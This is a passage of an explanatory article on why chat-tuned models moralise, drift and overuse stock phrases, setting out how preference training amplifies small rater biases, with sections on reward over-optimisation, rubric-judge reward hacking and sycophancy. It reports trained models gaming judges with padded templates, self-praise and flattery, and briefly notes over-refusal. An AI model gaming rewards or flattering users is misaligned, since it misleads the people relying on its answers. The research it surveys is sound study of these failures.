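# Moralising, irrelevant references and drift in chat-tuned language models, and their link to preference training

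## What are these failures, and how is a chat model trained?

A chat-tuned language model is first trained at length on ordinary text, then trained further to answer people as an assistant. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. These models handle most everyday questions well, but users complain that they lecture, mention things nobody brought up, overuse the same few phrases, or wander off the question. Some researchers suspect that these habits come partly from preference training, the part of the further training that makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answer that people, or other models, have preferred.

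Someone might ask a chat model a harmless question, such as how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. Most people would want only the answer, "about six minutes". The four faulty replies below are invented.

- Moralising: "About six minutes. Before you cook it, please consider whether eating eggs is fair to the hens, and try to make choices you can be proud of."
- An irrelevant reference: "About six minutes. People with type 2 diabetes often find that a regular breakfast keeps their blood sugar steadier."
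- Stock phrases: "Great question! A perfect egg isn't just about time, it's about balance. About six minutes. I hope this helps!"
- Drift: "Hard-boiled eggs take about eleven minutes and peel more easily after a spell in iced water. For egg salad, chop them once they are cold."

Three of the four replies contain the right answer, so a test that only checked for "six minutes" would pass them. All four fail because nothing in the context justifies the extra material or, in the last reply, any of the text. Context here means the question, the user's earlier messages, the developer's instructions, and the real hazards of the task. If the user had mentioned their diabetes and asked for breakfast ideas, the sentence about blood sugar would be welcome. The hens would be central to the answer if the user had asked whether eating eggs is wrong.

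That test gives a definition for each failure. Moralising is unrequested moral judgement, warning or advice about how the user ought to think or act. An unrequested warning does not count if a hazard gives a reason for it. For example, someone who asks how to clean a bath with bleach and vinegar needs to be told about chlorine gas. An irrelevant reference brings in a subject that neither the user nor the task has raised. A verbal tic is a recurring expression that the context gives little reason to use, a definition close to the one in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026). Because a tic has to recur, a single reply is only weak evidence of one. Drift is movement away from what the user asked, either within one answer or over a long conversation.

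### Where the test comes from

The philosopher Paul Grice worked out the underlying idea for human conversation. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) treats talk as a cooperative activity and lists maxims that speakers normally expect one another to follow. The categories that matter most here are Relation, whose one maxim is "Be relevant," and Quantity, whose two maxims are to give as much information as the exchange requires and to give no more. In Grice's examples, someone who needs four screws to mend a car expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. Someone mixing a cake does not expect to be handed a good book, or even an oven cloth, although the cloth may be useful later.

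The irrelevant reference breaks the maxim of relation. Stock phrases mostly break quantity, since they add words and almost no information. The drifting reply breaks both, because it includes unneeded material and omits what the user needed. Moralising can break either one. Which one it breaks matters little, as Grice himself doubted that he needed the rule against saying too much, since the rule about relevance might already cover it.

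Grice also noticed that surplus information can mislead as well as waste time, because the hearer may assume it has a point and look for one. In one of his examples, a man says that a mutual friend is getting on well at a bank, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. Nobody had asked about prison, so the listener wonders what the speaker is hinting at. Similarly, a user who asks about eggs and gets a remark about their conscience may take it as an accusation, whether or not a language model can intend one.

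Several groups have applied the maxims to machines. *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (2023), a survey, uses Grice's categories to sort the failures of conversation models. In *Language Models in Dialogue* (2024), Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues rewrote the maxims as requirements for a reply. For example, a reply should contain no unnecessary details and should not shift the conversation unnaturally to unrelated subjects. They define the topic as whatever both parties currently recognise as the focus, so a user is free to change the subject and the model should follow.

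The weakness of Grice's maxims is their vagueness. Grice admitted that his one-line maxim of relation hid hard questions, such as how people legitimately change the subject. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2022) finds that the maxims are valid across many kinds of conversation, but that what satisfies them varies from one kind to another. The maxims can also conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) notes that a speaker may have to choose between telling a listener less than they want and asserting something without enough evidence. A caveat in a medical answer is often an honest way to handle that conflict, so caveats are not failures in themselves.

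Two careful raters can therefore disagree about a borderline reply, and any count of these failures depends on the raters' instructions. *Not What, But How* (2026), a framework for auditing model replies, has a judge give each reply a yes-or-no label for each maxim. These labels are easy to count, but a reply with one stray clause gets the same label as a reply with three stray paragraphs.

### Factual error and sycophancy

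Relevance is separate from truth, which Grice put under a different category, quality. Miehling and colleagues do the same. The sentence about diabetes and breakfast may well be true, but it is still irrelevant.

In the reverse case, a user writes that fifteen minutes of boiling gives a soft yolk, and the model replies, "Exactly right, you clearly know your eggs." The reply is short and on topic, but it is false and sycophantic. Wu and colleagues identify sycophancy by unsupported agreement, disproportionate praise, unwarranted moral validation, or a model's reversing its answer under pressure when the user has offered no new evidence. If the model gives the same compliment in every conversation, the compliment is also a verbal tic, so one reply can contain an error, sycophancy and a tic. A researcher can find a tic by counting phrases across comparable conversations, but detecting sycophancy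 requires checking what the model endorsed against what the facts warranted.

### From text predictor to assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer has the model predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, largely from the web. The resulting model can write fluently but does not reliably answer questions, because it has not yet been trained to. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a pretrained model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the same question about Germany and then Italy. He also prints a longer sample from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta with no chat training. Given the opening words of a sentence about the American president in 2006, the model supplies George W. Bush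 and then continues with text about an internet gambling law and a convention on new plant varieties.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects example prompts with good answers, written by people or by other models, and trains the model to imitate the answers. The training method is still next-token prediction, now applied to these examples. Markers in the text show which part comes from the user and which from the assistant, so that the model continues in the assistant's role. By Lambert's account, OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT recipe used about 10,000 examples, while Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million, mostly generated by other language models.

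Imitation gives a model one answer to copy but doesn't show it that one acceptable answer is better than another. Nobody knows how to write a formula for "better", so developers use preference data instead, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*. The developer samples two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater says which is preferable. Aalto University's *Instruction Tuning and RLHF*, an introductory course page, lists helpfulness, accuracy, harmlessness and clarity as typical criteria, and notes that the thumbs-up button in a chat window can feed the same kind of dataset. In its simplest form, the label records only which whole answer the rater preferred, not which sentence made it preferable.

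At first, most raters were people. Language models now often provide the labels too, and Lambert devotes a chapter to this shift from human to synthetic data. In one current method, the judging model grades answers against a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular prompt.

### Scores, reinforcement learning and DPO

People cannot judge each of the millions of answers that a model may produce in training, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. It usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model.

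The step from choices to numbers relies on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, traces its use for this purpose to work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017. Write *r*(*x*, *A*) for the score of answer *A* to prompt *x*. The probability that a rater prefers *A* to *B* is then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

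where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If *A* scores 1.3 and *B* scores 1.0, the difference is 0.3 and the formula gives about 57%. Raters would pick *B* the other 43% of the time. Only the difference counts, so scores of 101.3 and 101.0 would give the same result. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

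According to *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), the formula assumes that the rater has an underlying reward function and makes choices that reflect it with some randomness. But real datasets pool many raters with different tastes, and a reward model that takes only the prompt and the answer as input has to give each answer a single score for all of them.

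Reinforcement learning then puts the scores to use. The language model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The developer repeats this many times. Left to itself the procedure could push the model a long way from anything it produced before, so developers usually subtract a cost for moving away, the KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another). The full objective is

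$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the model it started from, and *y* is an answer that π produces. The first term is the average score and the second is the penalty. The developer chooses β, and a larger value keeps the model closer to its starting point, which leaves less room to raise the score. The penalty limits how far the model moves whether or not the score is right. Aalto University cautions that the scores only approximate the preferences in the data, so raising them does not guarantee that answers are helpful or true.

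Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula and the comparison with the starting model, but replaces the learned score with β times the logarithm of a ratio, the probability that the model now gives an answer divided by the probability that the starting model gave it. Training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's. DPO has fewer components than reinforcement learning, and Lambert dates its wide adoption in openly published models to late 2023.

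### Safety fine-tuning and real training runs

Safety fine-tuning is the part of this later training that teaches a model to refuse risky requests, redirect them or answer with added caution. Developers can do this without a separate algorithm, by writing refusals into the SFT examples or by labelling pairs of answers so that the careful one is preferred to the reckless one. A model that learns this too broadly will refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, which researchers call over-refusal.

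Real training runs are more complicated than this sequence. After its SFT and preference stages, Tülu 3 adds reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Lambert writes that by 2026 leading commercial models went through many rounds of training, and some developers now train a set of specialist models and then use them all to teach a single final model.

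This makes it hard for an outsider to say which stage produced a given habit. The most direct way to find out is to compare saved copies of one model from before and after a stage. Lambert's appendix *Beyond “Just Style”* does this on a small scale, with two answers from the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model to a question about reinforcement learning from human feedback. The SFT copy gives four paragraphs of plain prose. The copy with DPO training gives similar information at greater length, with five numbered points and separate lists of applications and challenges. One pair of answers can only illustrate a difference, since either copy might answer differently on a second try. A proper comparison needs many prompts and access to both copies, and the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training.

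## How can a slight preference become a fixed habit?

Suppose raters slightly prefer replies that end with "I hope this helps!" They choose the one with the sign-off 57% of the time when two replies are otherwise equally good. Depending on the settings of the training run, a model that learns from their choices may end up using the phrase in half its replies, or in nearly all of them, rather than just a little more than before.

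The reason lies in the training objective. For any one prompt, the best trade-off between the average score and the KL penalty has an exact solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here π* is the model at the optimum, and *Z*(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer's new probability is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(reward / β). Physicists call this form the Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

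The proof is short, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets it out. Imagine moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another. At the optimum no such move can improve the objective, so a little extra probability must be worth the same on every answer. Up to a constant, that worth is *r*(*y*) − β log(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)), the answer's reward minus the marginal cost of the penalty. Setting it equal to a constant for all answers and rearranging gives

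$$\log \pi(y) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + \frac{r(y)}{\beta} + \text{constant}$$

and taking exponentials gives the solution above. Because the penalty works on logarithms, extra reward multiplies an answer's probability instead of adding to it.

Now take two answers, *A* and *B*, that differ only in that *A* has the sign-off, and suppose the sign-off earns a reward bonus *d*. Dividing the formula for *A* by the formula for *B* removes *Z*(*x*) and leaves the old ratio of probabilities times exp(*d*/β). If the bonus is the same for every answer, and answers with and without the sign-off are otherwise alike in score, the same factor applies to the habit as a whole:

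$$\text{odds after training} = \text{odds before training} \times e^{d/\beta}$$

The odds are the share of replies that have the habit divided by the share that don't.

### The sign-off, worked through

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 57% preference corresponds to a score difference *d* of 0.3. Suppose the sign-off appears in 5% of replies before training, which makes its odds 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. With β = 0.1, training multiplies these odds by e³, or about 20, which raises them to about 1.06, a share of 51%. With the same rater preference but β = 0.05, training multiplies the odds by e⁶, or about 403, and the share reaches 96%.

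| Share before training | Share after, β = 0.1 | Share after, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 96% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 29% |

The penalty for moving away from the starting model permits a tenfold increase in how often a short phrase appears, because adding the phrase to half of all replies doesn't change the probabilities very much. With β = 0.1, going from 5% to 51% of replies raises the average score by 0.139 and the penalty by 0.087. Going from 5% to 100% would raise the score by 0.285 and the penalty by 0.300, which is why the optimum lies near the middle.

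The table's second row describes a context where the sign-off was rare from the start, perhaps because the user has asked for a single line of code to paste into a file. The factor is the same, so the sign-off goes from one reply in a thousand to one in fifty, or to more than one in four with the weaker penalty. The formula accounts for whether the phrase suits the request only through the reward, which would have to give a smaller or negative bonus where the phrase is out of place. If the bonus is the same in every context, the habit spreads to contexts where it does not fit.

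Repeated training compounds the effect. If a developer trains the model again from where the last round ended, with the same bonus, the odds of the rewarded behaviour rise by the same factor again. Two rounds at β = 0.1 have the same result as one round at β = 0.05, because each round penalises only the distance from its own starting point.

### Where real training departs from the calculation

The calculation assumes a constant bonus, no competing rewards, and training that reaches the optimum. None of these holds exactly.

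The amount that a real reward model adds to the score for a habit varies from answer to answer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general rule for any habit that an answer either has or lacks, and apply it to agreement with a user's false belief. Their result amounts to replacing exp(*d*/β) with the average of exp(reward/β) over answers with the habit, divided by the same average over answers without it. Very high scores dominate an average of exponentials, so under strong training a few agreeable answers with very high scores can make agreement more common even if agreeable answers score worse on average.

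They also tested the direction of the effect. For each question in which the user hinted at a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then used best-of-*n* sampling, generating several fresh replies to each question and keeping the one with the highest score. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. This is good evidence that a habit grows or shrinks depending on whether it scores above or below the alternative. It is weaker evidence about full training runs, because best-of-*n* selects among a model's replies without changing the model.

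Competing rewards can cancel much of a bonus. If a reward model adds 0.3 for the sign-off and takes off 0.2 for wasted words, the net bonus is 0.1, and with β = 0.1 the habit goes from 5% to only about 13%. An added reward can also outweigh the others. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* that OpenAI shipped a GPT-4o update on 25 April 2025 that made the model validate almost anything users told it, and withdrew it three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and by OpenAI's account this reward overpowered the main ones. Offline tests had looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a release.

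A training run that ends before reaching the optimum will leave the habit below its calculated share. Training can also narrow a model's output more than the formula implies. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when β is small and the model cannot represent the ideal distribution, training tends towards a few high-scoring outputs. *ARMOR* (2026) finds a related weakness in the usual KL penalty, which penalises a model for writing what the starting model would rarely have written, but not for dropping good answers that it used to give. A model can then collapse onto shortcuts already present in the starting model with little penalty. A phrase that the starting model already used fairly often would be such a shortcut.

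The odds formula therefore indicates the direction of change and how sharply the change depends on β, but it cannot predict how often a particular product will use a particular phrase.

### Why DPO has the same optimum

DPO has no separate reward model, so it might seem to escape this arithmetic. But Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues obtained the method from the same solution, by solving it for the reward:

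$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

*Z*(*x*) is impractical to compute because it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so the *Z* terms cancel. This leaves each reward's log-ratio term, which DPO uses as its score.

In the sign-off example, DPO adjusts the model's probabilities to reproduce the raters' 57% preference. This requires β times the logarithm of the change in odds to equal 0.3, so the odds must change by a factor of exp(0.3/β), the same as before.

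The equivalence holds in theory if the model can represent any distribution and has enough data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that DPO departs from the reinforcement-learning solution when the model is less flexible. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) adds that the match depends on an assumption that can fail. When it does, DPO optimises only how much more the trained model favours the preferred answer than the starting model did. Neither result corrects for biased labels, so if raters favour the sign-off, both methods start from data that favour it.

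### Over-optimisation

A habit can spread without doing much harm. Over-optimisation is worse, because the reward score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. An over-optimised model gets better at earning the score, even on new prompts, but the score no longer tracks what users want. The signs he lists from early chat models include stock phrases such as "Certainly!", hedging, repetition and excessive apology.

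*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the experiment that later work builds on. Asking people to judge answers throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used the labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3-type language models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the gold model.

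At first both scores rose. Later the gold score peaked and fell while the small model's score went on rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a simple curve. If *k* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data, then

$$\text{gold score} = k\,(a - b \log k)$$

On this curve, the entire gain is lost once *k* reaches about 2.7 times its value at the peak. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but the size of the language model had little effect on how much it over-optimised.

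In Gao and colleagues' runs, the KL penalty achieved no more than stopping training early, because the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. They also point out that a very small but well-aimed change can greatly alter behaviour while adding little KL divergence, which fits the sign-off example. The experiment is also limited because the gold model is itself a learned model and labelled every pair more consistently than people would.

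DPO shows the same rise and fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two similar methods with seven values of β each. GPT-4 then compared the summaries with human-written ones. As the models moved further from their starting point, their win rates rose and then fell. Runs with a weak penalty (low β) often did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, deteriorated almost at once. Correcting for length, a well-known bias in preference data, did not fix the problem.

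Newer work has not overturned this. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) again found over-optimisation in DPO-type methods under a weak penalty, and proposed reweighting the data, which avoided the problem in its own tests. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) still treats over-optimisation as a problem to be solved, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) takes the rise and fall as established for both kinds of training.

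### Rubrics and model judges

Many developers now replace the learned reward model with a language model that judges each answer against a rubric. The experiment closest to the sign-off example uses this set-up. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a fixed bonus of 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer showed a chosen habit. They tested four habits (particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a set format) on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, using one dataset of instruction-following tasks and one of health questions.

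The habit took over in six of the eight runs. In five of those six, its frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 training steps after it took hold. The model that learned to praise itself on health questions scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, compared with 47.4 for a model that had the same training without the bonus and 42.8 for the original model.

Blessings never took hold in the instruction-following tasks, nor did the set format in the health questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model produced both too rarely for training to reinforce them. The odds formula has no minimum frequency, but reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model produces. On the instruction-following tasks, the favoured words took hold at about step 116, but self-praise did not until step 478. Early in training, the favoured words tended to appear in good answers and self-praise in bad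 ones. A habit seems to spread sooner when it accompanies good answers, because training rewards the two together.

This can happen without a planted bonus, because the rubric itself can contain a context-blind one. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with a weaker judge, and had a stronger judge from another developer grade the same answers every 20 steps. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Late answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and on the science questions every one of them ran to the length limit. The researchers point to generic criteria such as "well-organized", which recur across many rubrics, so one template can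 earn credit on all of them.

If the strong judge had only been harsher than the weaker one, its curve would have been lower, but it would not have turned down while the other rose. Yang and colleagues concede that the strong judge's errors might have changed as the answers changed, but the templates in the answers suggest that this is unlikely to be the full explanation.

Better judges help up to a point. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had a panel of three frontier models recheck the criteria that the training judge marked as newly met. On medical questions, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. Yet on 78.4% of prompts, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), judges who saw no rubric still preferred the original model's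 answers to those of the model trained with the strong judge. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly gave credit for including things, so the model lost little by adding unnecessary material.

*Checking the Checkers*, a survey, also describes an experiment in which models learned to exploit judges of every size that graded without first reasoning. Models trained with judges that reasoned before grading produced answers that fooled the gold judge too, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. A rising score from a stronger judge therefore doesn't prove that the answers have improved.

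## What do raters and reward models favour besides a good answer?

The sign-off calculation used an invented 57% preference. In 2024, Singhal and colleagues checked which answers won in preference datasets and found that longer ones tended to win. This correlation doesn't show why, since raters may have liked the extra words themselves or something useful in them.

A better test changes one feature of an answer and keeps the rest the same. If the reward model's score changes, that feature is probably the cause. People can then judge the same two versions, which shows whether the reward model's scores match human preferences.

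### Five features, edited one at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran this test on five features of model-written text:

- Length: more words for much the same content.
- Structure: lists and numbered points in place of prose.
- Jargon: technical terms that the question does not call for.
- Sycophancy: agreement with the user's opinion, or praise for it.
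- Vagueness: many general claims in place of a few specific ones.

The researchers used 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena (also called LMArena), a public site where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as that modern art is just lazy. For vagueness, they used questions about research on language technology, where a vague answer is clearly worse.

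GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, rather than comparing the first with the original answer, because a rewrite can change other things by accident and those changes would tend to appear in both rewrites. The appendix has the instruction for removing flattery where the instruction for removing structure should be. This is probably a copying error, but if GPT-4o received that instruction, the structure pairs did not isolate structure.

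Four open reward models scored the pairs, and three general-purpose language models judged them. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority decided. Paid online workers judged the pairs for four of the features, while the researchers judged the vagueness pairs because the questions required expertise. Excluding ties and split votes left 85 to 98 pairs per feature.

| Feature added | Reward models chose that version | People chose that version |
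|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | slightly less often than people | about 50% |

The reward models' preference for structured answers is the largest figure in the table but the least worrying, because people also nearly always chose the structured answer. The preference for length is more worrying, because the reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time and people chose it only a third of the time. The human figure is based on about 90 pairs, so it could be off by ten percentage points in either direction, but that would not close the gap.

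Similar overall rates can hide disagreements about individual pairs, so Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured miscalibration, the share of pairs on which the reward model and the human majority chose differently. Reward models and people picked the sycophantic version at similar rates but disagreed on 40.6% of pairs. For vagueness and jargon, miscalibration exceeded 50%, which is slightly worse than choosing at random. The average over the five features was 39.4%.

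The general-purpose models had a different weakness, choosing the sycophantic answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs. Developers who use such models to label preference data may therefore be adding a bias toward sycophancy that the human raters in this study did not show.

### From the data to the reward model

All four reward models were trained on the same preference data, Skywork, so the researchers examined 2,500 of its answer pairs for the source of these preferences. When only one answer had list formatting, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Training a reward model to predict these choices can therefore teach it to give higher scores to answers with lists or jargon.

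The researchers then measured how each feature correlated with the choices of people and of reward models on the edited pairs, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average correlation was −0.12 for people, who mildly disliked the features, and +0.36 for reward models, which moderately favoured them.

This fits the idea that training amplifies a slight skew in the data, but ordinary pairs of answers differ in many ways at once. For example, raters slightly favoured jargon in the Skywork data, yet rejected it about four times in five when it was the main difference between two answers. Jargon in the Skywork data probably accompanied something raters valued, such as expertise, and the reward models learned to credit the jargon itself.

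Retraining gives more direct evidence because it tests whether changing the data changes the bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. This gave the models examples in which the answer with the feature lost. The average gap between the models' choice rates and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

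Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where miscalibration fell by about 23 and 17 points. For length it fell by 3.4 points, which could easily be chance in a sample of this size. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. These rises could also be chance, though the researchers suggest that the retraining overcorrected, since the reward models had not favoured either feature more than people did. So a fairly small amount of new data can change what a reward model favours. It is less certain that the skews in the original data created the biases, because nobody trained a second reward model on the same data with the skews removed.

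A bias can also come from an earlier round of training. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared an open reward model before and after training on HH-RLHF, a set of 160,800 pairs of conversations that Anthropic collected to teach helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the conversations for 19 features, and a regression estimated how many points of reward were associated with each. The estimate for harmlessness rose from −0.85 points to +2.09, as intended. Eloquence was already associated with 1.40 extra points before this training, which reduced the figure to 0.81.

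After training, the reward model still scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of pairs. Raters' mistakes may explain some of these disagreements. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the raters on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model had disagreed with them both before and after training, compared with 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed with them both times. But two language models can share a bias, so their agreement doesn't prove the raters wrong.

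### Newer reward models can penalise length

Developers have known about length bias for years and have tried to remove it from their training data. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models to see whether this had worked. Four are recent models that rank near the top of a standard benchmark, three from Skywork and one from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth is a 2023 model built on an older architecture, DeBERTa.

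The length test used school mathematics problems, where a solution can be made longer without becoming less correct. Each problem had a wrong solution, a correct one of similar length (averaging 171 words) and a padded version of the correct one (averaging 477 words). A good reward model should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one, and do so equally often whether or not the correct one is padded.

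| Reward model | Short correct solution beats the wrong one | Padded correct solution beats the wrong one | Padded, with the researchers' correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Allen Institute, 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork Qwen, 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork Qwen, 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork Llama, 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa shows the familiar bias toward longer answers. It cannot distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of the same length, but it picks the correct one 84% of the time when that one is longer. The four newer models are biased against longer answers. The Allen Institute's model drops from 81% to 56% accuracy when the correct solution is padded, so it often scores a shorter, incorrect solution higher. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had selected to remove the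 bias toward length. A reader might reasonably mark down a correct solution padded to nearly three times its length, but not below a wrong one.

On RewardBench 2, a benchmark covering many kinds of request, all four newer reward models still tended to score longer answers higher. That could be a bias, or the longer answers there could be better.

### Confidence, agreement, order and style

The reward models also penalised expressions of uncertainty. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of a correct answer reduced how often it scored higher than a wrong one by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Hedging lowered the scores of wrong answers too. On school mathematics questions, the Skywork Llama model scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher than the confident version in only 0.7% of cases. A language model trained on such scores gets a higher reward for sounding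 sure, whether or not it is right.

To test for sycophancy, the researchers kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a line in which the user suggested a wrong answer. With that line added, an answer agreeing with the user scored highest 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the reward model. Even 24% is a substantial failure rate, because the model had originally scored all of these questions correctly.

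Two further biases had received little or no study in reward models. One is sensitivity to the order of answer options. When a question listed its options in a sentence, the newer models picked the correct answer more often if it came first than if it came last, though the effect varied greatly. For the Skywork Llama model, the gap was 24 percentage points on mathematics and zero on another set of questions.

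Reward models can also favour or penalise the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues took 4,800 answers and calculated how probable each was under ten language models. An answer that is unusually probable under one model, compared with the other nine, resembles that model's writing. The correlation between this resemblance and the reward averaged about 0.1, but for some models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. At 0.4, resemblance to one model's style would account for about 16% of the variation in how a reward model ranks answers.

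The researchers tried to remove all these biases except the one for style with the same correction. Just before a reward model produces its score, it represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, **h**. To correct for length, the researchers averaged these lists over padded answers, averaged them over concise answers, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction **p** that stands for verbosity. They then removed the part of **h** that lies along this direction,

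$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

and let the reward model compute its score from **h**′. With α = 1, nothing along **p** remains. The method needs a few hundred examples and no retraining.

The correction worked well for hedging, where the average penalty fell from 22.6 points to about zero, and fairly well for length. The bias for answer order shrank in some models and barely changed in others. Removing the directions for length, order and hedging together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. A test closer to actual use applied best-of-*n* sampling to mathematics problems, with 64 solutions to each. There, the length correction raised the share of correct picks slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

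The correction failed on sycophancy. On school mathematics, it cut the Allen Institute model's agreement with users who were right from 96% to 28% in cases where the reward model had been wrong. Agreement with users who were wrong rose from 76% to 89%. Fein and colleagues conclude that no single direction separates agreeing with the user from recognising a good answer, because the two overlap in the model's internal representation. They also argue that a single correction cannot remove the bias for style, because style is mixed up with content.

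Most of these tests use questions with a checkable answer. They show what the reward models favour, but the researchers did not train a language model against those reward models to see which biases it would pick up. The link between these biases and a chatbot's habits therefore depends on the training experiments in the previous section.

### What human raters reward

Reward models learn from raters' labels, so what the raters liked matters. The studies so far tested features that the researchers had chosen in advance. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead identifies the features from the data.

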